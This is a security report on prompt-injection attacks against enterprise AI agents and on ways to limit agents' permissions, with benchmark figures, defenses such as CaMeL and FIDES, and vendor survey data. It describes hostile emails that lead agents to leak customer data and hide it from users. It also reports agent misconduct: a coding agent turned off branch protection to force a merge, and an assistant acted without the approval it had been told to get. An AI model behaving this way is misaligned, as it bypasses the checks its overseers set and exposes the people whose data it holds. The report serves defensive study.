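The safeguards in the last column are probes that inspect what the agent reads. In the browser test, a classifier also checked the agent's actions. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without them. The probes would therefore help much more against someone who sends one email than against someone who sends hundreds. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test because real attackers can't usually practice on the exact system they will attack.

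Exposure also varies by type of task, but the order differs between tests. In Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, computer use was the weakest area for Fable 5.1 (4.1% with 15 attempts) and coding was much safer (0.3%). With Shade, coding was far weaker than computer use. A company that read only one of these tests could therefore be misled about which of its agents was more exposed.

The coding results also depend on which model answered. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request as a possible cybersecurity risk, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, the older model received about 64% of requests, including every one that led to a successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests answered by the newer model, Fable 5.1, did. These results suggest that the newer model is more resistant, and that a safeguard against cybersecurity risks increased the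 risk from prompt injection. But the comparison isn't fair, because the classifier determined which requests each model received and may have diverted the most dangerous ones to the older model.

Models have become more resistant to prompt injection during 2026. VentureBeat reported that, without safeguards, injections in a graphical interface succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in only two of the 14 computer-use scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released three weeks after Fable 5.1, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test.

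Results from different developers are harder to compare. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Sol model was 97.13% robust against indirect injection and 99.99% robust against direct injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). A failure rate of about 3% could be good or bad, depending on how hard the attacker tried. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Shade results for another company's model but warns against using them to compare models, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on Claude.

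PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* ran one set of attacks against 22 models. It adapted tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and planted attacks modeled on ones its researchers had found in real products. These are some of the results, with five attempts per case:

| Model | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
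| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 51.4% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded more often in PromptArmor's benchmark with five attempts than in Gray Swan's with 15. PromptArmor sells AI security services and promotes its benchmark as having the highest success rates on leading models, so it had reason to look for attacks that work. But the differences between models are too large for this incentive to explain, since an attack that almost always works on Grok 4.5 rarely works on Gemini 4 Carbon.

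Another security vendor, Alice, found much higher failure rates. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight models as company agents in 147 scenarios, and every leading model failed in most of them. Both vendors describe their scenarios as realistic enterprise work, so that description alone is a poor guide to how hard a test is.

No developer has eliminated the risk. Gray Swan's public competition drew more than 272,000 attempts, and participants found successful attacks on every model. They also had to hide the attack from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* explains that users tend to see only an agent's final response, so an agent can cause harm and then give an answer that shows no sign of it. An employee at Harrow Lamps who checks the assistant's draft replies could therefore approve a good reply after the assistant had sent customer data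 elsewhere.

### Designs that limit what an injected model can do

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defenses, none of which restricts what a model can do after an injection succeeds. CaMeL and FIDES add such restrictions by applying information-flow control to agents. Both keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich described CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose an employee at Harrow Lamps asks the assistant to answer the latest email by telling the customer where the parcel is. CaMeL would turn the request into a short program like this one:

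```
email  = read_latest_email("help")
number = extract("order number", email)
order  = find_order(number)
status = track_parcel(order.parcel_number)
draft_reply(email.sender, status)
```

It works as follows:

1. A "privileged" model reads the employee's request and writes the program. It never sees the email.
2. Ordinary software runs the program one line at a time.
3. For the "extract" line, a separate "quarantined" model reads the email and returns the order number. This model has no tools.
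4. The software labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the company's policies. One policy might allow the assistant to look up an order only if it belongs to the person who sent the email.

If the email contains an instruction to look up a hundred customers and send their phone numbers to a website, nothing happens, because no line of the program does that. The email could still cause the quarantined model to return another customer's order number, and the policy in step 5 would have to catch this. The simpler label tracking described earlier blocked the parcel lookup along with the theft. CaMeL labels each value separately, so a policy can let the parcel number go to the carrier while preventing phone numbers from being sent out.

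On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without defenses. The guarantee covers the assistant's actions but not the accuracy of its text, so a malicious email could still lead to a misleading summary. CaMeL also works poorly when the right action depends on the content of untrusted text, because the privileged model has to write the program before any model has read the email. This seriously limits its use on a support desk, where one customer may want a refund and the next an address change.

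FIDES is more flexible. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft described it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). The main model chooses one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent, and the software tracks two labels: whether information is trustworthy and who may see it. For the same request, FIDES would work like this:

1. The main model calls the tool that reads the mailbox.
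2. The software stores the email in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
3. The main model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have an isolated model answer a narrow question about the email, such as whether the customer wants a refund.
4. If the main model does need to read the email, the software opens the variable and marks the whole conversation as untrusted.
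5. Before any consequential action, the software checks the labels. It can refuse to change an order if the conversation is untrusted, or refuse to send information to someone who may not see it.

The narrow question in step 3 makes FIDES flexible. A yes-or-no answer can guide the next step but leaves an attacker almost no room to insert instructions. The checks are fixed rules, so rewording an email cannot get around them as long as the labels and policies are right. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES could complete a broad range of AgentDojo tasks under these guarantees.

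A newer system, Multi-CaMeL, covers teams of agents that pass work to one another. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that James Peters-Gill and colleagues measured no successful attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On another benchmark, the system's task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of a system that protected each agent separately.

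Companies can also use a much simpler rule. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a home system of several agents in which a small program runs before every tool call. Once an agent has read a web page, the program blocks it from writing, sending or running anything for the rest of that session. This resembles Meta's Rule of Two and, like that rule, can block legitimate work.

### Estimating how likely a path is to work

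The path search described earlier would report the same four theft paths whether Harrow Lamps' assistant ran on Gemini 4 Carbon or Grok 4.5, although an injection is far more likely to work on Grok 4.5. Few discovery tools estimate how likely an injection is to work, and the laboratory results show why this is difficult to estimate.

If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

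```
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

If *p* is 0.1%, the rate for Fable 5.1 with one attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker who sends 200 emails has an 18% chance of success. If *p* is 12.8%, the same model's rate against the stronger coding attacker with safeguards on, an attacker who sends only 20 emails has a more than 90% chance. Knowing which model an agent uses is therefore not enough to estimate the risk.

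The chance of a successful attack on a model also varies by scenario. In the original coding test, 9.26% of attempts succeeded without safeguards. If all 40 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts on each would almost certainly have produced at least one success in every scenario, but nine had none. An average rate could therefore be far from the true rate for any one of a company's agents, in either direction.

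Some firms rate susceptibility to prompt injection. The security vendor Reco gave Anthropic's Fable a risk score of 0.044, which it classes as low. The score also covers other risks, such as whether the model can be persuaded to produce forbidden content, so it isn't the probability that a planted email will succeed. The size of the test is unclear, because Reco reports 431 evaluations across 10 agent snapshots, 99 scenarios and 3 surfaces, which would give 2,970 if every combination were tested. A review called AIRQ rated whole agents instead of models. According to Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), only 11% of the 100 agents it covered could withstand a single hostile document, and coding and computer-use agents were the most exposed.

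A company can get more relevant evidence by testing its own agents with harmless injections. Saxton did this with a fake council web page about garbage collection that contained six hidden instructions, including one to email configuration files to an outside address. The software that extracted the page's text dropped two of the instructions, so only four reached the agents. The agents obeyed none of them in three runs, and a check afterward found no new files or sent mail. Saxton still relies on the blocking program, because the agents might obey instructions that are worded differently.

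Harrow Lamps could send a similar email to its own help address. If the assistant obeyed, the company would know the path was exploitable and could move it to the top of the list. If the assistant ignored it, the company would know only that one message had failed against one version of the model. The company would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model or passed requests to an older one.

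## Experiments on cutting permissions to what is needed

Removing a permission limits the harm an injected agent can do, however likely the injection is to succeed. The hard part is working out which permissions an account needs. Discovery tools usually estimate this from logs. They take the account's effective permissions and subtract those it used during an observation window, such as the last 90 days:

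```
apparent excess = permissions granted − permissions used in the window
```

This could work well for Harrow Lamps's support-bot, since it would show that the bot doesn't need its write permission. An administrator could then remove the permission without breaking anything.

### Permissions that an account rarely uses

Suppose Harrow Lamps has another service account, backup-bot, which copies the customer database every night and restores it after a failure. Failures happen once a year on average, at random times. A 90-day window would contain an average of 90/365, or about 0.25, failures. The chance that it contains none is:

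```
e^(−90/365) ≈ 0.78
```

The restore permission would therefore look unused 78% of the time. If an administrator removed it, a three-month trial would probably look like a success, because the chance of needing the permission in those 90 days is only 22%. The chance of needing it within a year is 63%, and when it was needed, backup-bot would fail while the database was down.

Lengthening the window reduces misses only slowly. A one-year window would still miss the permission 37% of the time, and getting this down to 5% would take three years of logs. Jobs with a fixed date are easier to catch. A 90-day window misses an annual tax report about 75% of the time, but a full-year window always includes it.

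Long windows also preserve access that an account no longer needs. This matters for policy mining, in which software writes a new policy from the logs. Suppose an old account has ten permissions that it needs about once a year each. Every month, it also stops needing one permission that it had been using daily. If the software grants only what it finds in the window, the average results are:

| Window | Needed permissions wrongly removed | Outdated permissions kept |
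|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9.2 | 1 |
| 90 days | 7.8 | 3 |
| 1 year | 3.7 | 12 |
| 3 years | 0.5 | 36 |

No window avoids both errors. The software can also generalize, for example by combining the logs of several accounts that do the same job. This prevents some wrongful denials, but it gives each account access it may never use. Administrators tend to hear only about wrongful denials, since excess access causes no complaints.

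Logs also record what an account did, which may differ from what it should have done. If an employee had used support-bot's key to correct orders by hand, the write permission would count as used. Past behavior is even less reliable as a guide for agents, because they can choose different steps after a model update. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about agent identity, warns that an agent with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and delete entire datasets. Policy mining could treat such an action as normal once it appeared in the log.

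### Policies for each task

Some newer systems set permissions for one task at a time. If an employee asks Harrow Lamps's assistant to tell the latest customer where a parcel is, the software might create this policy:

```
allow  read_email    only the newest message in "help"
allow  find_order    only if the customer sent that message
allow  track_parcel  only for that order's parcel number
allow  draft_reply   only to the sender
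deny   everything else
```

The software then checks every tool call against the policy. A planted instruction to look up a hundred customers would fail, even though support-bot's account could read their records. The policy has to come from the employee's request, because an attacker could influence a policy based on the email. This creates the same difficulty as in CaMeL, since the policy blocks an address change if the customer also asks for one.

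Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 systems that let users have different permission policies. Eight came from peer-reviewed papers, 12 from preprints and one from an open-source project. The review compares how much work the systems give users, whether their rules have a formal basis, and whether enforcement is deterministic, meaning that it doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. These six systems show the range:

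| System | Where the policy comes from | Formal rules | Deterministic enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Structured rules that the user can program | Yes | Yes |
| MiniScope | A solver that finds the smallest set of privileges needed | Yes | Yes |
| ceLLMate | An AI prediction from the context | No | Yes |
| VeriSafe Agent | An AI prediction from the context | Yes | No |
| AC4A | Plain language or a list of choices | Partly | No |
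| FORGE | Plain language | Yes | Yes |

Progent gives users precise control and a choice of three responses to a violation, but somebody has to write the rules. Predicting the policy removes that work, but the prediction may be wrong. Michael and Roesner conclude that no system combines low effort, formal rules and deterministic enforcement. However, they list FORGE under all three headings, so their conclusion may be too strong.

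Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. None has a proof that its enforcement software works correctly. The review classifies designs and does not measure how many attacks they stop or how many legitimate tasks they block. Alhindi's AgentDojo experiment measured both, but it used permissions taken from the benchmark's solutions, which these systems would not have.

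### Predicting what users would allow

Software could also learn from a user's earlier decisions. In a survey for *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. Each participant saw 20 scenarios in which the assistant needed permission to give personal data to a tool, such as a travel booking service. For each item of data, they could share it always, share it this time, refuse this time or refuse always. Five of the scenarios included data the task didn't require.

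Participants shared too much far more often than too little. None of them shared exactly the items the tool needed, and only 18.7% made the right choice at least 90% of the time. They shared about 78% of the unnecessary items they mistook for necessary ones, and about 38% even of those they correctly identified as unnecessary.

The researchers then built a prediction model that combines two methods. In the first, OpenAI's o3-mini language model predicts a user's next decision from their earlier decisions and details such as their age range and attitude to privacy. The second, collaborative filtering, is common in recommendation systems and predicts a user's choice from the choices of similar users. The combined model gives o3-mini the most confident collaborative filtering predictions as extra examples.

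Wu and colleagues tested it on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants, who had allowed 5,244 of the requests and refused the other 2,319. The first row below is a simple rule for comparison:

| Method | Requests decided | Accuracy | Refusals wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 100% | 69.3% | 100% |
| Model, no earlier decisions | 100% | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| Model, decisions from 1–4 earlier queries | 100% | 77.7% | 25.4% |
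| Model, full history | 100% | 85.1% | 15.2% |
| Model, full history, most confident predictions only | 25.9% | 94.4% | Not reported |

For a new user, the model was less accurate than a rule that allowed everything, although it respected most refusals. With a full history, it would have shared about 350 items against users' wishes and withheld about 780 that they were willing to share. Restricting it to its most confident predictions reduces the errors, but out of 1,000 requests it would decide only 259, get about 15 of those wrong, and ask the user about the other 741.

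The model did worst on some of the most sensitive data. It predicted every decision about fitness goals correctly, but its accuracy for payment details was 59.1%. Most of those errors were overly cautious, since it refused 87.5% of the payment details that users would have shared. In the social category, which included text messages and dating apps, it allowed sharing in 23.3% of the cases where users refused. Accuracy also varied between users. It was 100% for 12.7% of them, but averaged 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth.

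These figures may overstate how well the model predicts answers, because the test included only "always" and "never" answers. More than half of participants' answers were for one time only, and those may well be harder to predict. The participants' choices were also hypothetical, and the test didn't include an attacker trying to influence the model.

A more basic problem is that the model learns what people choose, which may not be what a task requires. Even a model that predicted those choices perfectly would reproduce people's oversharing. It would be especially unsuitable for Harrow Lamps, where an employee's willingness to share a customer's phone number doesn't make the disclosure acceptable.

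### Permissions in commercial agents

Michael and Roesner also tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They found that the products tended to either ask for approval often or give the user little control.

ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission policy, and users could not grant it in advance. In agent mode, which operates a remote browser, the researchers could not set permissions for the browser, and ChatGPT opened Gmail there without asking. Claude had a "Needs approval" setting but once created an email draft without asking. The browser's technical record marked the action as not requiring approval, and Claude said it had inferred permission from the prompt. Claude Cowork users could not use the app to revoke its access to a folder. A new session started without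 the old permissions, but a reopened session still had them.

Codex was more transparent. A language model could review actions in place of the user only if the user turned on that setting, which then applied to every tool in the session. The researchers could not inspect any of the products' internal code, and the settings may have changed since June.

NIST warns that frequent approval requests from agents can train people to click "allow" without thinking. It compares the requests to an attack in which a criminal sends a user login notifications until the user approves one to make them stop. If people click without thinking, a record of the click would be poor evidence that anyone had agreed to the action.

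### Standing, short-lived and delegated access

Most of the methods so far are meant to determine which permissions an agent should have. A company can also limit how long the agent has them and whose authority it uses.

| | Standing access | Short-lived access for one task | Acting for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | A key or account that works until someone revokes it | A token for one task that soon expires | A token for some of a user's rights |
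| If a thief copies the credential | It may work for years | It works only until the token expires | It works within the user's rights until the token expires |
| If the agent obeys a planted instruction | It can use everything the account allows | It can use only what the task allows | It can use everything the token and the user's rights allow |
| Main cost | Someone has to find and remove old access | A service has to issue the right token every time | The agent inherits the user's excess access |

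Developers often give an agent a long-lived API key because standing access is the fastest kind to set up. NIST points out that such a key doesn't prove who is using it and often gives broad access to a service.

A token's short lifetime and narrow scope protect against different attacks. Suppose Harrow Lamps gave its assistant the per-customer token suggested earlier and made it expire after five minutes. Someone who found an old token in a log couldn't use it. But the short lifetime would do little against a planted instruction, because the assistant reads the email while the token is valid. Only the limit to one customer's orders would stop the theft of other customers' data.

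Short-lived access also helps with permissions that an account rarely uses. Backup-bot could request one hour of permission to restore the database after a failure, instead of holding that permission all the time. Nobody would then have to guess from 90 days of logs whether the account still needed it. But the service that grants requests would have to keep working during the failure, and if a person had to approve them, someone would need to be available at night. A discovery tool would also have to count the right to request access as part of the account's effective permissions, or it would miss that backup-bot can restore the database.

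If an employee gives an agent their password, the system the agent logs in to can't tell the two apart and records the agent's actions as the employee's. With proper delegation, the agent has its own identity and a token that links it to the employee. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but not a longer chain of agents.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), an industry proposal, would give each agent a short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts, such as a signature of its current code and model. Other systems would check these facts before every critical operation. This could reveal that someone had altered an agent, but not that an agent was following malicious instructions in an email.

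### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST recommends that companies give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and link them to the user or system operating it. *Back to the Future* argues that much of the necessary technology already exists. Besides OAuth, it points to SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, which can give agents short-lived credentials. Another standard, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copied only the token couldn't use it. Newer specifications would let an agent request permission for a particular action, or ensure that permissions shrink as one agent passes work to another.

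For agents that run on an employee's computer, NIST suggests a sandbox that limits what they can access. It also mentions "flight plans", which let a person approve a planned set of actions and could reduce the number of approval requests. NIST describes the risks of poor practice in detail but does not measure how much these controls improve security or how much they cost.

The planned NIST project covers agents that companies run themselves and, for now, excludes outside agents from untrusted sources. Booth and colleagues propose tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that this information could be used in applying a policy before the agent acts. At Harrow Lamps, the assistant might be allowed to change an address at an employee's request but not because of an email. This would bring information-flow control into the systems that manage identities, although the draft doesn't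 specify how.

The main output would be a practice guide with examples built from commercial products. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft received more than 600 formal responses. NIST (2026) finalized separate guidelines on protecting access tokens in September. In October, it followed *Back to the Future* with a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In November, the NCCoE was still describing the agent identity project as "potential" and considering whether a demonstration would be the best approach.

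## What company logs and surveys show about agents' access

Evidence about agents' access in real companies comes from telemetry (records that software collects automatically) and surveys of security staff. Security vendors collect much of the telemetry and pay for many of the surveys. Telemetry can show that an agent still has a working key, but only in companies that use the vendor's product. Surveys cover more companies but record what people believe about their systems.

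### Idle agents with working credentials

Arrakis Security studied thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, gives these results:

| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Had not run for 60 days | 76% | Enabled agents |
| Had not run for 180 days | 44% | Enabled agents |
| Had at least one unsecured trigger | 22.9% | All agents studied |
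| Had a connection to a service classed as sensitive | 70% | All agents studied |
| Had no verified DLP coverage on that connection | 99.4% | Agents with a sensitive connection |
| Used keys or tokens that never expire, stored in their settings | 19% | All agents studied |

Some agents run only once a month or once a quarter, so an idle agent may not be abandoned. But these schedules probably can't explain the 76%. An agent that runs every 91 days counts as idle for the last 31, after it passes the 60-day mark. If every agent ran quarterly, on evenly spread dates, about 34% would count as idle at any one time, and none would go 180 days without running.

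Token Security, another vendor, found that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never been used, although their credentials still worked. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), the company says this is because many businesses treat agents as disposable experiments. Tal Baron, the head of Arrakis, says nobody removes unused agents because in most companies nobody owns them. OWASP put this problem, which it calls improper offboarding, at the top of its list.

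An idle agent does no harm until somebody starts it or steals its key. About a quarter of the dormant agents in the Arrakis study had an unsigned webhook that worked from outside the company. A webhook is a web address that starts a program when it receives a request, and a signature lets the program check who sent the request. Without a signature, anyone who knows the address may be able to run the agent with all its stored credentials. The risk depends on what the agent does when it runs. If Harrow Lamps had a forgotten agent that posted weekly sales totals to a staff chat, a stranger could do little except post the totals again. An agent that acted on the text of each request would be much more dangerous.

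The DLP figure is among the hardest in the study to interpret. Arrakis looked for verified coverage, so it may have missed companies that inspect the same traffic with a product it did not confirm. The sensitive services also included marketing platforms and AI services. Many agents routinely call an outside language model, so a connection to a "sensitive" service doesn't show that an agent handles sensitive data. Still, low coverage would fit with Microsoft's warning that existing DLP policies don't automatically apply to new agents.

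Arrakis also found agents that could pass work to other agents running under their own credentials. The first agent then receives results it had no permission to obtain directly, even though its own permissions have not changed. A discovery tool that lists only the first agent's permissions would understate what that agent can reach.

### How agents use the access they have

A developer asked a coding agent to merge a change into a project, but the project's protection rules blocked the merge. The agent turned off the protection, merged the change and turned the protection back on. The security vendor Pluto found this in the agent's conversation log, according to *Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026). A posture scan an hour earlier or later would have shown the protection in place. But it could also have reported that the agent had permission to turn the protection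 off, and removing that permission would have prevented the incident.

Pluto counted 74,037 findings that it rated medium risk or higher in AI conversations from September and October 2026. It classed 55% as tool misuse, in which an agent uses tools it legitimately has in a way that puts data or systems at risk. In under 1%, prompt injection hijacked an agent's goal.

These are shares of the alerts from one detection system, so they don't show how common each problem is. Under 1% means at most 740 findings. The detectors tested in *When Benchmarks Lie* found anywhere from 8% of attacks to nearly all of them. If Pluto's system found 8%, 740 detected hijacks would imply about 9,250 real ones. If most of the 740 were false alarms, the true number could be far lower. There could also be few hijacks because few attackers tried, so a low count doesn't show that the agents could resist attacks.

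Pluto also found that 94% of organizations that use agents heavily had at least one session in which someone had turned off permission prompts, letting the agent run commands without asking. Pluto defines heavy use as at least 1,000 sessions a month that report a permission setting. With 1,000 independent sessions, the chance of at least one without prompts would be 94% even if only 0.28% of sessions, about three in 1,000, ran that way. The true share may be much higher, but the 94% figure doesn't show that it is. Yotam Perkal, Pluto's research director, likewise says the figure "isn't a share of users."

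Pluto also reports that an agent deleted a folder and everything in it on 47% of the machines where Pluto had raised a critical alert. Developers routinely delete folders of temporary files, and Pluto describes the alerts as pattern matches that it has not confirmed as attacks.

The comparison between types of work is more useful, because the same system rated every session. It gave a medium or higher risk rating to 10.2% of coding sessions and 10.6% of sessions spent building automations or agents, but only 3.2% of sessions that produced other output, such as documents. Part of the difference may be that coding sessions contain more commands for the rules to match. In the median organization, 55% of the people using coding agents were not developers, but Pluto has not published how their risk ratings compare with those of developers.

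### Why a vendor's customers are not typical

Companies don't buy security products at random. A company may buy one because it has just had a leak or knows that its accounts are in disorder. Suppose 20% of all companies have a serious problem with abandoned agents, and these companies are three times as likely as others to become customers. The share of customers with the problem would be:

```
(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 43%
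```

The vendor could then truthfully report that 43% of the companies it scanned had the problem, more than twice the share among all companies. The bias could also go the other way, since companies that buy a new kind of security product may be more careful than average. Without data on companies that didn't buy the product, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

Pooling agents from different customers also distorts the results. If one customer lets every employee create agents with a few clicks and has 3,000 of them, while 20 others have 50 each, the first customer supplies three-quarters of the sample. A figure such as "76% of agents" may then mainly describe that customer.

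Logs also omit anything the product isn't connected to. The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 outside products with built-in AI were not covered by single sign-on, the shared login a company uses to control access to its applications. By default, identity systems give companies only a limited view of such products. The figure doesn't show how many of them a typical company has. Reco found that four in five AI tools ran without IT oversight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight*. Reco sells software for finding such tools, and a tool without IT oversight may still be harmless.

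### Overshared files

Microsoft 365 Copilot follows each user's permissions, so it can expose any file a company has shared too widely. In *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, John (2026) traces this excess access to sites shared with the whole company, public links, and groups nobody has reviewed for years.

Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks that companies run into when they introduce Copilot. Michael Bargury, a founder of the security company Zenity, says his firm has seen "many cases" of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had it. Neither statement gives a rate, and a vendor could measure one in several ways. Suppose Harrow Lamps has 50,000 files with these properties:

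| What the vendor counts | Files | Share of all files |
|---|---|---|
| Open to every employee | 12,000 | 24% |
| Open to every employee and sensitive | 150 | 0.3% |
| Also retrieved by Copilot in the past month | 12 | 0.024% |
| Also shown to someone who had no business seeing them | 2 | 0.004% |

A vendor could use any of these as its measure of oversharing. The 24% includes the holiday calendar and the fire-safety instructions. The last row is closest to actual harm, but software can't calculate it from permissions alone because someone has to decide who should have seen each file. The second row is probably the most useful for deciding what to fix, although it depends on how well the tool recognizes sensitive files.

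Settings that look right in a scan can also fail in use. John notes that Microsoft admitted in February 2026 that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarize users' confidential emails even where DLP policies should have prevented it.

### Old credentials and unused permissions

A thief can use a leaked credential until somebody revokes it or it expires. GitGuardian, which sells a secret scanner, reported in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* that developers had exposed 23.8 million new secrets in public code on GitHub during 2024. It also found that 70% of the working secrets it had detected in 2022 were still valid, which shows that exposure alone often doesn't lead anyone to replace a key. Both figures describe public code, where strangers can see a secret immediately, so they are weak evidence of how many secrets are in companies' private files.

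Replacing credentials on a schedule, known as rotation, limits the damage from a leak that nobody notices. If a company replaces a key every 90 days and a thief copies it at a random moment, the copy works for another 45 days on average. SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (2026), on identity threat detection and response, found that 92% of organizations do not rotate the credentials of non-human identities every 90 days.

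Sophos, a security vendor, surveyed 5,000 IT and security leaders in 17 countries for its *State of Identity Security Report 2026* (2026). The company's summary, *State of Identity Security 2026* (2026), reports that 34% of organizations regularly audit or rotate service accounts and other non-human identities. This result is less extreme than SANS's but doesn't contradict it, because a company that reviews its accounts once a year and replaces keys only when something looks wrong could count as doing this regularly, yet would fail the 90-day test. Sophos also reports that weak management of non-human identities was a root cause in 41% of successful identity breaches, based on respondents' own explanations of what went wrong.

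The best-known older figure on excess permissions comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which found that identities in the major public clouds used only 1% of the permissions they held. Most companies did not have AI agents then, so agents did not create the problem. The figure exaggerates how much a company could safely remove. A ready-made cloud role can contain thousands of permissions, most of them for services the company doesn't use. Some of the rest may be needed only rarely, like backup-bot's permission to restore the database, which it needs about once a year.

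### Why identity ratios run from 10:1 to over 100:1

Vendors often illustrate the scale of the problem with the ratio of non-human identities to human ones. Microsoft's 2023 report put it at 10:1. myITforum's *The Identity Crisis No One Is Ready For* (2026) describes 45:1 and 80:1 as common. Sophos gives a maximum rather than an average, "as high as 100:1". Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* has the figure in its title, and the analysis that Otsuka and colleagues cited put the ratio at 144:1.

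It would be wrong to read these as a rising trend, because the counts may cover different things. Harrow Lamps, with 25 employees, could produce almost any of them:

| What counts as a non-human identity | Number | Ratio to employees |
|---|---|---|
| Service accounts and cloud roles | 250 | 10:1 |
| The above, plus API keys and OAuth tokens | 1,125 | 45:1 |
| The above, plus certificates and SSH keys | 2,000 | 80:1 |
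| The above, plus every temporary identity created in the past month | 3,600 | 144:1 |

The last row depends heavily on timing. A program that starts a new container every hour creates about 720 identities in a month but may have only one at any moment. The number of humans can vary too. If only ten employees have public cloud accounts, the 250 service accounts and roles give a ratio of 25:1 for the cloud alone.

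The method of averaging can make an even larger difference. If a small software company has 10 employees and 5,000 non-human identities (500:1), and a larger firm has 1,000 employees and 10,000 identities (10:1), the average of the two ratios is 255:1. Dividing total identities by total employees gives about 15:1. Both calculations are correct, but the first gives each company equal weight, while the second gives each employee equal weight.

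Even a carefully defined ratio is a poor measure of risk. If Harrow Lamps replaced one shared service account with ten accounts with fewer permissions each, its ratio would rise even though its security would improve. Following NIST's advice to give each agent its own identifier would also raise the ratio.

In the SANS survey of more than 500 security professionals, 76% of organizations said that their non-human identities (NHIs) were growing in number. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*, presents this share of organizations as the size of the increase. The survey result doesn't support that, since an organization that had added a single account could have reported growth.

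### What surveys ask about agents' behavior

Several surveys in 2026 asked whether agents had caused trouble. The answers range from 29% to 95%, and much of the difference may come from the questions:

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), for Cequence Security | An agent went outside its intended scope or authorized access, with measurable impact | 29% |
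| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| EMA, for Cequence Security | As in the first row, but including near misses | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| Survey of 1,100 decision-makers, October 2026 | At least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | About 75% |
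| Gartner survey of infrastructure leaders | An agent-related incident in the past year | 95% |

TechInformed gives the most detail on the EMA survey. EMA, a research and consulting firm, surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers at organizations with 1,000 or more employees that were using or evaluating agents. The survey's 65% combines the 29% who reported a measurable impact with the 36% who reported a near miss that someone caught in time. The impacts could be exposed data, financial loss, disruption or damage to reputation, and the report doesn't break them down by type or severity. Even for a random sample, the margin of error on the 65% would be about 7 percentage points either way. Of the respondents' organizations, 71% were headquartered in North America.

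EMA asked what had happened to most of the agent pilots that did not reach production, and 31% of respondents said they had been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned. The sponsor's summary, Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, presents this as 31% of all agentic AI pilots. The survey doesn't show that share, because it counted respondents rather than pilots and the question covered only pilots that did not reach production.

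Cequence found that 14% of organizations let agents connect to outside tools through MCP without restriction. Among those that restrict connections to an approved list, only 49% have a dedicated team that regularly maintains and audits the list.

In a Cloud Security Alliance survey for Zenity, 53% of respondents said agents had exceeded their permissions. Only 8% said agents never did, according to Business Wire. Many of the others may not have known. In another survey, commissioned by the identity vendor Aembit, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 68% of organizations could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, which gives them little basis for reporting how often agents exceed their permissions.

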